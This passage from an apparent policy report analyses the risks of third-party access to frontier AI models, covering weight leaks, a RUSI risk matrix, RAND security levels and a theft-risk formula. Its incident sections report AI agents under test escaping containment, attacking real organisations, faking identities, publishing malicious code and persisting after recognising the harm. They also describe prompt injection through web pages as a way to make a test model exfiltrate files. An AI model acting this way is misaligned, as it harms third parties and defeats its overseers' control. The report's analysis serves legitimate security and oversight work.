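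Published findings can reveal confidential material to an attentive reader. METR lets its staff say that it found one company's model stronger than another's on a set of tasks, but asks them to avoid saying, for example, that no company has anything close to a certain ability. The second kind of remark sounds vaguer but can reveal more, because a listener will assume that it draws on unreleased models from several companies. Recording refused requests can also expose material. A note that a company withheld the transcripts of a particular internal model confirms that the model exists, so the reviewer has to describe the gap without identifying what was withheld.

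Letting the developer read a text before publication catches such slips but gives it some influence over the wording. METR even shared its account of its own security incidents with several of the companies it works with, and made minor changes in response.

If a draft leaks, the developer may notice in its filter logs that strangers have started sending prompts closely resembling the unpublished one in the draft. This is at most weak evidence of a leak, since attackers often find the same trick independently.

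### The model acting from the reviewer's test systems

In some tests, the model itself can expose material without anyone stealing it. To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, testers give it tools and sometimes an internet connection, and they often turn off its safeguards. Telling the model to stay inside the exercise does not prevent it from leaving. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, cautions testers against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model.

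The material exposed depends on what the test machine can reach. A model with an open connection could send out the test questions, its own transcripts or a password stored on the machine. If the reviewer keeps several clients' files on the same network, the model could in principle reach those too.

Most known cases from 2026 involve harm to third parties. In 10 of 122 runs of one exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, agents under test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from three developers compromised outside organisations during tests with the commercial evaluator Irregular.

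A mistake in the set-up is enough to expose material if the model is capable of exploiting it. A spy could also take advantage by planting hidden instructions on a web page that the model reads during the test, causing it to send files out. In the British case, the sign was unusual data transfers leaving the research systems, which the institute contained within about an hour of discovering what had happened. It has since added monitoring of tests while they run, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. Organisations that a model targets sometimes have their own evidence. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that agents in another body's evaluation probed its site and impersonated staff, without reaching private data.

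### Why closing one route may not help much

Each of the three causes can expose material by several of these routes. Suppose the material is a list of a model's unfixed weaknesses. A spy can recruit a reviewer, break into their storage, steal their login or plant instructions for a model under test. A disgruntled reviewer can photograph the list in the clean room, copy it from their own files or slip the crucial prompt into the appendix of a paper. The list can also end up by accident in the wrong database, in an email to the wrong person or on a screen that faces the corridor.

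Spies choose their route and accidents don't, which changes what a precaution is worth. Take two routes and suppose, purely for illustration, that one offers a spy a 3% chance of success in a year and the other 2%. If the spy picks the better one, closing it completely lowers the risk only from 3% to 2%. If the same figures are instead the yearly chances of two independent accidents, the total is

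$$1 - 0.97 \times 0.98 \approx 4.9\%,$$

and closing the first route removes well over half of it. Real spies may try several routes in turn, which puts them somewhere between the two cases. Precautions against espionage therefore have to cover the routes together, whereas precautions against accidents pay off one at a time.

Accidental exposure can also make theft easier. In May 2026 METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get at frontier models. The services they probed included the faulty web tool, which METR had put online by mistake. If they had found the bug, the accidental exposure would have led to a theft.

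### The RUSI taskforce's ratings

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is the most detailed public attempt to rate these dangers, and it starts from what an attacker achieves rather than the route the attacker takes. It reports the work of a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025, on defining the risks, matching them to kinds of access, and reducing them. Across the workshops and separate consultations, 39 experts contributed, from frontier developers, evaluators, cybersecurity, government and civil society. Participants commented on drafts between the workshops, and they and other specialists reviewed the paper in early 2026.

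The taskforce distinguishes seven categories of risk:

- Model theft means getting a working copy, whether by stealing the weights or by distillation.
- Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the training process to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation is a lasting change to the model, such as a hidden trigger or the removal of a safety control.
- A jailbreak or other safety bypass leaves the model itself unchanged, and a jailbreak's effect ends with the session.
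- Accidental exposure needs no adversary.
- Credential compromise means that someone else obtains a reviewer's login or key.
- Access persistence means that access stays open after the agreed period and someone exploits it.

An eighth column covers weaponisation, meaning the use of a model to do real harm. The taskforce treats this as a possible outcome of the others.

The Access–Risk Matrix rates eight kinds of access against each of these columns. HIGH means the access is a primary means of the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. MED means the access helps meaningfully but is not the main mechanism, and LOW means its contribution is indirect or limited.

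| What the reviewer can do | Risk | Rating | The taskforce's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the model's internals | Model theft | HIGH | Someone could copy the weights directly |
| Query the model | Model theft | MED | Systematic queries allow distillation |
| Query the model | Safety bypass | HIGH | Patterns in its refusals show what its safety training misses |
| Change the model's internals | Manipulation | HIGH | Poisoning, hidden triggers, removal of safety controls |
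| See evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | HIGH | Sensitive findings and methods could get out |

These ratings are not probabilities, and a developer who reads HIGH as "likely" will misjudge the risk. Querying is rated HIGH for safety bypass because people bypass safeguards through queries. But millions of customers can also query the model, so a reviewer's ordinary account adds almost no exposure, and a reviewer whose model has no safeguards has nothing to bypass. Similarly, a changed model endangers customers only if they use the changed copy, so a reviewer who fine-tunes a separate copy can misuse it but cannot poison the product.

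Hurel and colleagues rate the theft risk from reading a model's internals as HIGH, but this rating covers weights and activations together. They adopt the levels AL1 to AL3 but count reading the weights as part of AL3, whereas the original levels do not include the weights file. The risk of direct theft is probably much lower than HIGH if a developer gives reviewers activations and keeps the weights on its own servers.

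The rating for evaluation results is the most useful of the five because people tend to treat deeper model access as the only serious danger. Hurel and colleagues place querying and evaluation results among the lowest-risk kinds of access overall, but rate evaluation results HIGH for accidental exposure. METR's stray transcripts are consistent with that rating, and they came to light too late to have influenced the matrix.

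The evidence for the ratings is uneven. The theft and manipulation columns cite published attacks, while the accidental-exposure column has one citation and the credential column has none. The real-world examples in the taxonomy need not involve reviewers. The matrix gives no rating for credential compromise through access to a model's tools and surroundings. This looks like an oversight, because Hurel and colleagues count API credentials as part of that access and elsewhere list credential compromise among its dangers. They describe all the ratings as indicative and expect them to change as data on real incidents accumulate.

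The taskforce's scope also has gaps. It covered evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators or law enforcement, even though a government tester's systems are an obvious target for foreign intelligence. It also focused on human actions and excluded misbehaviour by the model itself, so the matrix does not cover most of what happened at the British institute.

Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in how much access reviewers get, so its support might have encouraged an exaggerated picture of the dangers. There is little sign of that in the advice, since the first recommendation in RUSI's summary is not to let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation. Evaluators, who have the opposite interest, also took part. The lack of data on how often such losses happen is a better reason for caution than the funding.

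### Shared reviewers and small reviewers

The matrix rates one reviewer's access to one developer's model. As reviewers multiply and take on more clients, two further effects appear.

The first is concentration. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators can gather expertise on scheming in one organization and spread the effort across several developers, but only if such reviews become normal. The economic argument is sound, but it means that a successful evaluator ends up holding secrets from many of the leading companies, and a single theft or error there could expose all of them. The tests that went wrong at Irregular involved models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI.

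Suppose five developers each have their own reviewer, and each reviewer has a 1% chance a year of losing its client's material. The chance that at least one developer suffers a loss in a given year is $1 - 0.99^5$, about 4.9%, and a loss would normally affect just one company. If all five instead share one equally secure reviewer, the chance of any loss falls to 1%, but all five would lose material together. The average number of affected developers is 0.05 a year in both cases, so sharing is worse on average only if the shared reviewer is more likely to lose material than a separate one. Spies will try harder to steal five companies' secrets than one's, but a reviewer with five clients can afford better protection.

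Reviewers can reduce the damage by separating their staff by project. At METR, only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can produce or see its outputs, and everyone refers to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". This limits what one bribed employee could sell, but it gives much less protection against someone who takes over an administrator account that controls access to all the projects. It also doesn't stop a person who works on two companies' models in succession from carrying knowledge from one to the other. To address that problem, Brundage and colleagues describe clean teams, whose members see confidential information but stay out of their own organisation's competitive decisions. Clean teams suit an audit firm that also sells consulting, but they help less at a small non-profit where the same few specialists handle every client.

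Small reviewers may also be much easier to break into than the companies they examine. METR is a useful example because it has been unusually open about its defences. In February 2026 it described strict login rules, a list of programs allowed on its computers and central monitoring. It also held a SOC 2 Type I certificate, an auditor's opinion that an organisation has suitably designed its controls as of a given date. The theft of its key in March bypassed these defences because the key was on a server that a researcher had set up personally. METR hired a security lead after the incidents and planned to recruit a full-time security engineer. Other small reviewers may be no better protected, but few have published enough to judge.

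Adding reviewers affects accidents and espionage differently. If ten reviewers each have an independent 1% chance of an accidental disclosure in a year, the chance of at least one is about 9.6%, nearly ten times as high as with a single reviewer. A spy looking for the easiest target cares mainly about the weakest of the ten, so an eleventh reviewer adds little to the risk of espionage unless its security is poor, in which case it can determine the risk for the whole group. Demand for reviewers is about to grow because the signatories of the Joint Commitment have promised to hire external auditors, and the field is so small that several signatories may hire the same firm.

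## What has gone wrong when outsiders had access

None of the well-known cases in which outside access to a model went wrong involved spies. Someone posted model weights that Meta had shared with researchers, and Meta lost control of them. A group of hobbyists got into a secret Anthropic model, so Anthropic lost control over who used it. A British government institute left an internet connection open to models it was testing, and the models misused it, putting people at risk who had nothing to do with the tests.

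### Meta's LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. The largest had 65 billion weights, and even the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's far bigger GPT-3 on most of Meta's tests. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for access through a form. Meta gave the people it approved the weights themselves, under a licence that ruled out commercial use, and after that only the recipients' promises kept the weights private.

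About a week later, a link to the weights appeared on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so Meta had no central copy to delete. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies, but the file kept circulating, and by mid-March hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, who was most likely someone Meta had approved or someone close to such a person. Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get round its approval process and that it still thought its strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

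In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the LLaMA model. They argued that Meta should have expected it to spread, given how few protections were in place, and warned of fraud, spam, malware and harassment. They also asked how Meta had assessed the risks beforehand. In July Meta loosened access, releasing the model's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

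The senators were right that the leak was foreseeable, because the number of people holding the file mattered more than how trustworthy each of them was. Suppose Meta had approved 1,000 people and each had only a 0.2% chance of letting the file out. The chance of at least one leak would have been

$$1 - 0.998^{1000} \approx 86\%.$$

With 20 equally reliable recipients it would have been about 4%. Weights also leak when companies give them to customers. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French developer Mistral said that an employee at one of its early customers had leaked an older model.

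The LLaMA leak is weak evidence about safety reviews. The recipients were doing their own research, not checking a claim by Meta. They also had the model weights, which reviewers at AL1 to AL3 do not, so those reviewers could not repeat this leak.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. In tests, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and had written working attacks on them. Anthropic gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model to find and repair software weaknesses. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the programme had 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and about 40 other organisations.

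On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, had been using Claude Mythos since the day it was announced. One member reportedly worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and had a working login. The group still needed the model's web address. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group guessed it from Anthropic's naming habits, helped by details from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to train AI.

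If that account is right, the worker's dishonesty was only part of the failure. The system also gave access to an account that seems to have had no need for this model. If the login had worked only for the models the contractor was evaluating, guessing the address correctly would have produced an error message. The Next Web fairly blames the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of a vendor, but a developer decides which accounts can use its models.

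The group had access to the model for at least two weeks. It reportedly avoided hacking tasks so as not to attract attention, and Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Nobody has reported that the group took any weights. Anthropic appears to have learned of the access because somebody talked to a journalist. A few curious people asking harmless questions look much like legitimate users, so without that conversation the access might have gone on for months. The group reportedly still had access when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote about the case on 23 April in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*.

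That April, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or touched its own systems. It did not confirm the details about the contractor's employee or Mercor. Those come from Bloomberg's unnamed source and the documents Bloomberg saw, and the other outlets repeated them, so the three articles are not independent confirmation. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it had the model but much weaker evidence of how it got in.

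David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner organisations probably had access. The same reasoning applies to the LLaMA leak, except that the access there was to files rather than logins. Lindner also concluded that China must already have broken in. The hobbyists' success shows that the route was easy, but it isn't evidence that anyone else took it.

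The contractor is also a poor proxy for an independent safety reviewer. The reports do not name it or describe its evaluations. If it was filling a gap in Anthropic's staffing, as much commercial testing does, its access created risk without providing any independent verification.

Testers have also given away access on purpose. In November 2024, a group of artists whom OpenAI had invited to try its unreleased video model, Sora, put up a web page that let anyone use it, to protest what they saw as unpaid work for the company's publicity. OpenAI noticed quickly because the page was public, and shut off access after about three hours. The other leak probably lasted weeks because hobbyists mostly want to keep their access, while protesters want attention.

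### The UK AI Security Institute's tests, July 2026

In the British case, Anthropic and OpenAI had deliberately given the institute models with some filters turned off, and the models acted against third parties while the institute was testing them. No outsider stole or leaked anything.

The institute was comparing an established cyber range, a simulated network for practising break-ins, with a new one. It ran seven models on them in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Virtual machines kept the agents apart from the institute's other systems. The institute left the internet on so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that stop ordinary customers from getting help with hacking. It wanted to measure the most the models could do.

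Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and one run of GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 treated a public open-source project as part of the exercise, tried to add malicious code to it, and invented people to vouch for the change. The project's volunteer maintainer rejected the change.

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%). These rates are less reliable than they look because agents in some runs found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so one out-of-bounds run could make another more likely.

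The agents' data transfers set off the institute's general security monitoring on the morning of 28 July, and staff were reading the agents' activity within minutes. By then about three days had passed since the first action, because nobody had set up monitoring of the runs themselves. The institute found no real-world harm, and no one has reported that developers' secrets leaked. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it, but in an isolated environment meant for running such code. The institute worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left there and to warn the users they had contacted. It said that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents.

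AISI accepted much of the blame. It had allowed open internet access for earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it thought trained models did not need that instruction. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear to the agent to have no legitimate solution. That mistake explains only some of the behaviour, since agents also overstepped their limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

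The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) was surprised that the institute had not restricted the agents' network at all, and with the filters also off he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". The institute had already pointed out that such settings had been common in the field. That makes the decision understandable, but the institute itself publishes advice on isolating models under test, and it could have limited the connection to the sites its agents needed.

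In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, the institute's researchers (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tried to find out how much of the fault lay with the model. They took a summary of the original run from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

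Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not, though the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected a test. The experiments are limited because they were simulations, so a model that concluded it was in one was correct. Even so, they are strong evidence against the institute's initial assumption that a well-trained model will stay within the exercise.

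Investigating the outside tester's mistake also required more access to sensitive material. The institute and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. The institute is now sharing the transcripts with METR, another outside tester, for an independent review.

### The same failures inside the developers

Anthropic and OpenAI had similar accidents in their own tests, and they disclosed them in the same month.

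After OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. The tests ran in an environment built by Irregular, the commercial evaluator. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because the two companies had misunderstood each other and neither had checked the connection.

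The effects were worse than in the British case. In one incident, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed in the hour or so it was available. It also used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's infrastructure. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic initially reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

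Anthropic first explained these incidents as mostly operational mistakes by models that believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew much of that explanation, because further experiments had convinced it that the models interpreted evidence in ways that suited the task and were willing to risk harm to finish it. It had also discovered a fourth incident, a break-in from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed it, and it went unnoticed for about seven months until staff found the transcripts while gathering material for an outside review by METR.

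OpenAI's incident involved no outside tester. Its models were meant to work without the internet, but one reached it on 26 May through a service that OpenAI used to supply software to test machines. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but its significance did not reach the people who later handled security. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In July OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage and resumed its tests, and the models soon reached the internet another way. OpenAI learned the full extent of the incident only after another alert on 19 July. By then agents had taken private data from Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging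 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| | UK institute | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | OpenAI, internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet connection | Open on purpose | Open by mistake | Closed, but models got round it |
| First known problem | 25 July | January | May |
| Discovery | 28 July | 24 July for three incidents, August for the fourth | 19–20 July, after missed signs |
| What revealed it | Unusual network traffic | A search of old transcripts | A security alert |
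| Effect on outsiders | Attempts that failed, no harm found | Data and credentials taken from real organisations | Private data and credentials taken from Hugging Face |

The government tester did best of the three on speed and damage but worst by rate. Its rate was about 8% (ten runs in 122), while Anthropic's was about one in 23,500 (six in 141,006). The rates are not fairly comparable, because every British run had an open connection, nobody has said how many of Anthropic's did, and the tasks differed. None of these measures supports a claim that outside testers are more or less reckless than developers.

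All three accounts involve difficult or broken tasks. Some of the British agents believed that their task had no proper solution, and two of Anthropic's models went looking elsewhere when they could not reach their intended target. At OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Developers often invite outside reviewers because they bring harder tests than the developer's own. Those tests may be more likely to provoke this behaviour, in which case the reviewers would need tighter containment than the developer uses for easier tests.

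### Why the record is thin

In no widely reported case has an auditor, a government tester or an independent safety reviewer leaked a developer's weights or passed its secrets to someone else. The closest cases are METR's two incidents, a stolen key and stray transcripts, which METR treated as near-misses. METR (2026) added that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no agent attacking third parties. This is mildly reassuring, but the record is a poor guide to the true rate of loss.

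Outside reviews of frontier models have been few and mostly short. The deeper access that developers promised in September 2026 has barely begun, so it has no track record yet.

The law doesn't require much disclosure either. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report stolen weights to the state only if the theft results in death or injury. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require reports of a short list of severe events, and only when they happen outside structured testing. It would not cover a break-in by a model during a reviewer's test. Both measures apply to developers, so if a small evaluator loses a folder of transcripts, only its contract may require it to report the loss.

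Contracts can also keep problems from becoming public. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any passage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. Readers know about these terms only because METR disclosed them. Reviewers also have their own reasons to stay silent, since admitting to a leak could lose them their next client. METR and the British institute are prominent in the record partly because they published their failures anyway, and a reviewer with a clean record may just have published less.

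METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. It has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That collection covers misbehaving models, so it would not include a bribed reviewer or a copied hard drive.

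Thefts that nobody notices are the hardest cases to count. The LLaMA leak became known because the leaker posted the file publicly, and the Discord group's access became known because someone told the press. A foreign intelligence service that obtained a reviewer's transcripts would do neither. The first two organisations Anthropic contacted had not noticed intrusions by models that made little effort to hide.

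A clean record, like a model's unbroken run of refusals, is limited evidence, and it is weaker still because some leaks are never discovered. If each review causes a leak with probability $r$, and each leak is discovered with probability $d$, then $n$ independent reviews without a known leak give 95% confidence only that $r$ is below about $3/(nd)$. For example, 100 reviews without a known leak would be compatible with a leak in about 6% of reviews if half of all leaks were discovered, and in about 30% if only one in ten were.

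## Estimating the reviewers' share of weight-theft risk

Too few reviews have taken place, and too few leaks come to light, for us to estimate from past cases how often a thief would get a developer's weights through a reviewer. The practical alternative is to start with the ways a thief could get the weights if there were no reviewers, then estimate how much risk reviewers add.

### How a thief could get the weights without a reviewer

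Estimates usually start from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American research institute that has long worked on national security. Six researchers, one of them from the evaluator now called Irregular, interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. From the interviews and published cases, they compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They included a vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if several experts vouched for secret attacks that had used it, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.

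The vectors fall into nine groups. Four involve running unauthorised code, four abuse existing logins, and four attack the access-control system itself. Three bypass that system, such as by finding a less protected copy of the weights. Five are specific to AI and include distillation, so RAND counts some ways of imitating a model as well as stealing its weights. Three use unusual routes into data and networks, such as wiretaps. Seven are physical, from leaving an infected USB stick in a car park to a military takeover of the building. Three run through suppliers, and five target people, with methods including bribery, extortion and sending an agent to apply for a job.

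A reviewer who uses the model on the developer's servers adds risk through only a handful of the 38 attack vectors. A thief could steal the reviewer's login, bribe the reviewer, or use the account to reconstruct parts of the model from its answers. If the reviewer holds a copy of the weights, a thief could use nearly every vector against the reviewer instead of the developer.

RAND also sorts attacks by the resources behind them into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each security level describes a system that would probably stop attacks in the matching class. The classes apply to individual operations, so the same intelligence agency could mount an OC4 attack on one company and an OC5 attack on another.

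| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Least privilege; a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; a log of visitors; security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; suppliers as secure as the developer |
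| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which the top states can run more than 100 times a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | OC5: the few operations that the most capable states put first | An isolated network for all weights not in production use; supervision of everyone with access |

RAND offers these measures as a rough guide, not a standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

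None of this gives the yearly probability of a theft. The experts did score how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, but the scores describe a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. They also count an attack as successful if it merely brings the thief nearer to the weights. Frontier developers are better protected than that, but attackers can try repeatedly. Twenty operations a year with a 0.5% chance each would give a yearly risk of

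$$1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 9.5\%.$$

Publicly known attacks are a poor guide to the reviewers' true share of the risk. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### How well developers protected their weights in 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. A company at that level can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled government hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the article, which relied on two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

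The objection is fair about precision, because an outsider can't see most of the controls that separate one level from the next. But Anthropic had already conceded the main point in its own risk report that August. It placed sophisticated insiders, and states that exploit a series of unknown software flaws, outside what its protections are meant to stop, and said that no frontier developer meets that standard. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a separate assessment, also puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, though it credits Anthropic with at least one SL4 measure, a list of approved programs that blocks all others.

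A blogger's commentary on the August document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists ten controls on the weights, including two-person approval for access, limits on outgoing data volume, and hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

There is less public evidence about other developers. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025) quoted Google's description of Gemini 2.5 as "aligned with RAND SL2", though Google may have improved its security since. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a warning that thieves could steal models from today's leading data centres, and probably from those still under construction. SL5 remains a distant goal. RAND judged it unachievable in 2024, and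 Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of their detailed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* only in May 2026.

The base risk also depends on how many people can reach the weights, a number developers generally don't publish. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a developer cut that number to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. Suppliers add to the number, and Anthropic expects its attack surface to grow as it rents computing power from providers whose security varies. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies also routinely show sensitive information to other outsiders, such as financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, who are hired to attack a company's systems.

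Suppose that 200 employees can reach a developer's model weights and that the developer gives six embedded reviewers the same access. If all 206 people were equally likely to steal or lose the weights, the reviewers would account for about 3% of the risk from people with access. The figure of 200 is invented, and with only 20 such employees the reviewers' share would be about 23%.

### Losses that involved no reviewer

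Several well-documented losses at AI companies had nothing to do with outside review. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied hundreds of confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres while secretly working with two companies in China. According to US prosecutors, he pasted the contents into a notes program on his work laptop, saved them as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He began copying in May 2022 and continued for about a year, but Google did not catch it until late 2023. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. His method worked because documents are small, and it would have failed with a file of several terabytes. This is one reason we can learn little about the theft of weights from the theft of training methods.

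In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned how its researchers design their models. The hacker had no known ties to a foreign government and reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024. According to AI Frontiers, a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, September 2026) reports a successful break-in that was part of a bug-hunting programme.

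Rivals can also copy much of what a model does without breaking in, through distillation. That same month the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six Chinese AI companies were distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation is a partial substitute for stealing weights, and Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as developers verify customers more strictly and make distillation harder.

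RAND reported in 2024 that at least one leading model, and perhaps two, had permanently leaked. The two candidates were Meta's LLaMA and a model from Mistral. In both cases, the leak seems to have come from outsiders to whom the developer had given a copy. Two cases are too few to estimate the reviewers' share of the risk as a percentage. But there is no well-known public case of a thief taking weights from a leading developer's own servers, so the limited evidence suggests that handing out copies is dangerous.

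### The formula and three cases

Let $b$ be the base risk of weight theft in a year, and let $r$ be the probability that a thief gets the weights through a reviewer in the same year. If the two are independent, the general formula given earlier makes the total risk $1 - (1-b)(1-r)$, or $b + r(1-b)$, and the added exposure $r(1-b)$. Dividing the added exposure by the total gives the reviewers' share:

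$$s = \frac{r(1-b)}{b + r(1-b)}.$$

The numbers in the following table are illustrations and not measurements.

| Situation | $b$ | $r$ | Added exposure | Reviewers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary developer, reviewers use the model on its servers | 10% | 0.1% | 0.09 points | 0.9% |
| Very secure developer, reviewers use the model on its servers | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1 points | 17% |
| Ordinary developer, reviewers hold copies of the weights | 10% | 3% | 2.7 points | 21% |

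One way to arrive at these values of $r$ is to split the theft into two steps. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone breaks into a reviewer's systems or recruits one of its staff. If the reviewer has only an account, the thief must still get from that account to the weights, and a 1% chance of doing so gives $r = 0.1\%$. If the reviewer has a copy of the weights, the thief only has to find it and get it out, and a 30% chance of that gives $r = 3\%$.

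The reviewers' share of the risk therefore depends much more on whether they can reach the weights than on how careful they are. If the chance of a break-in at the reviewer were 30% instead of 10%, the reviewers' share would rise from 0.9% to only 2.6% for an ordinary developer that keeps the weights on its own servers. Giving copies of the weights to reviewers with the original 10% chance of a break-in would raise the share from 0.9% to 21%.

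The share also rises when a developer improves the rest of its security, even if the reviewers become no more dangerous. The very secure developer has almost the same added exposure as the ordinary one, about a tenth of a percentage point, but its reviewers' share of the risk, 17%, is nearly 20 times as large. Refusing reviewers because of that share would penalise them for the developer's own good security. The ordinary developer that hands out copies has a similar share, but its reviewers add 27 times as much risk as the very secure developer's do. Added exposure is the better guide to whether to grant access, while the share is more useful for deciding where to improve security next.

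Turning the formula round gives the standard that reviewers would have to meet. To keep their share below 5%, $r$ has to stay under

$$\frac{0.05\,b}{0.95\,(1-b)},$$

which is about 0.6% when $b$ is 10% and about 0.03% when $b$ is 0.5%. A developer aiming for SL5 would thus need reviewers whose security is roughly 20 times better than an SL3 developer could accept.

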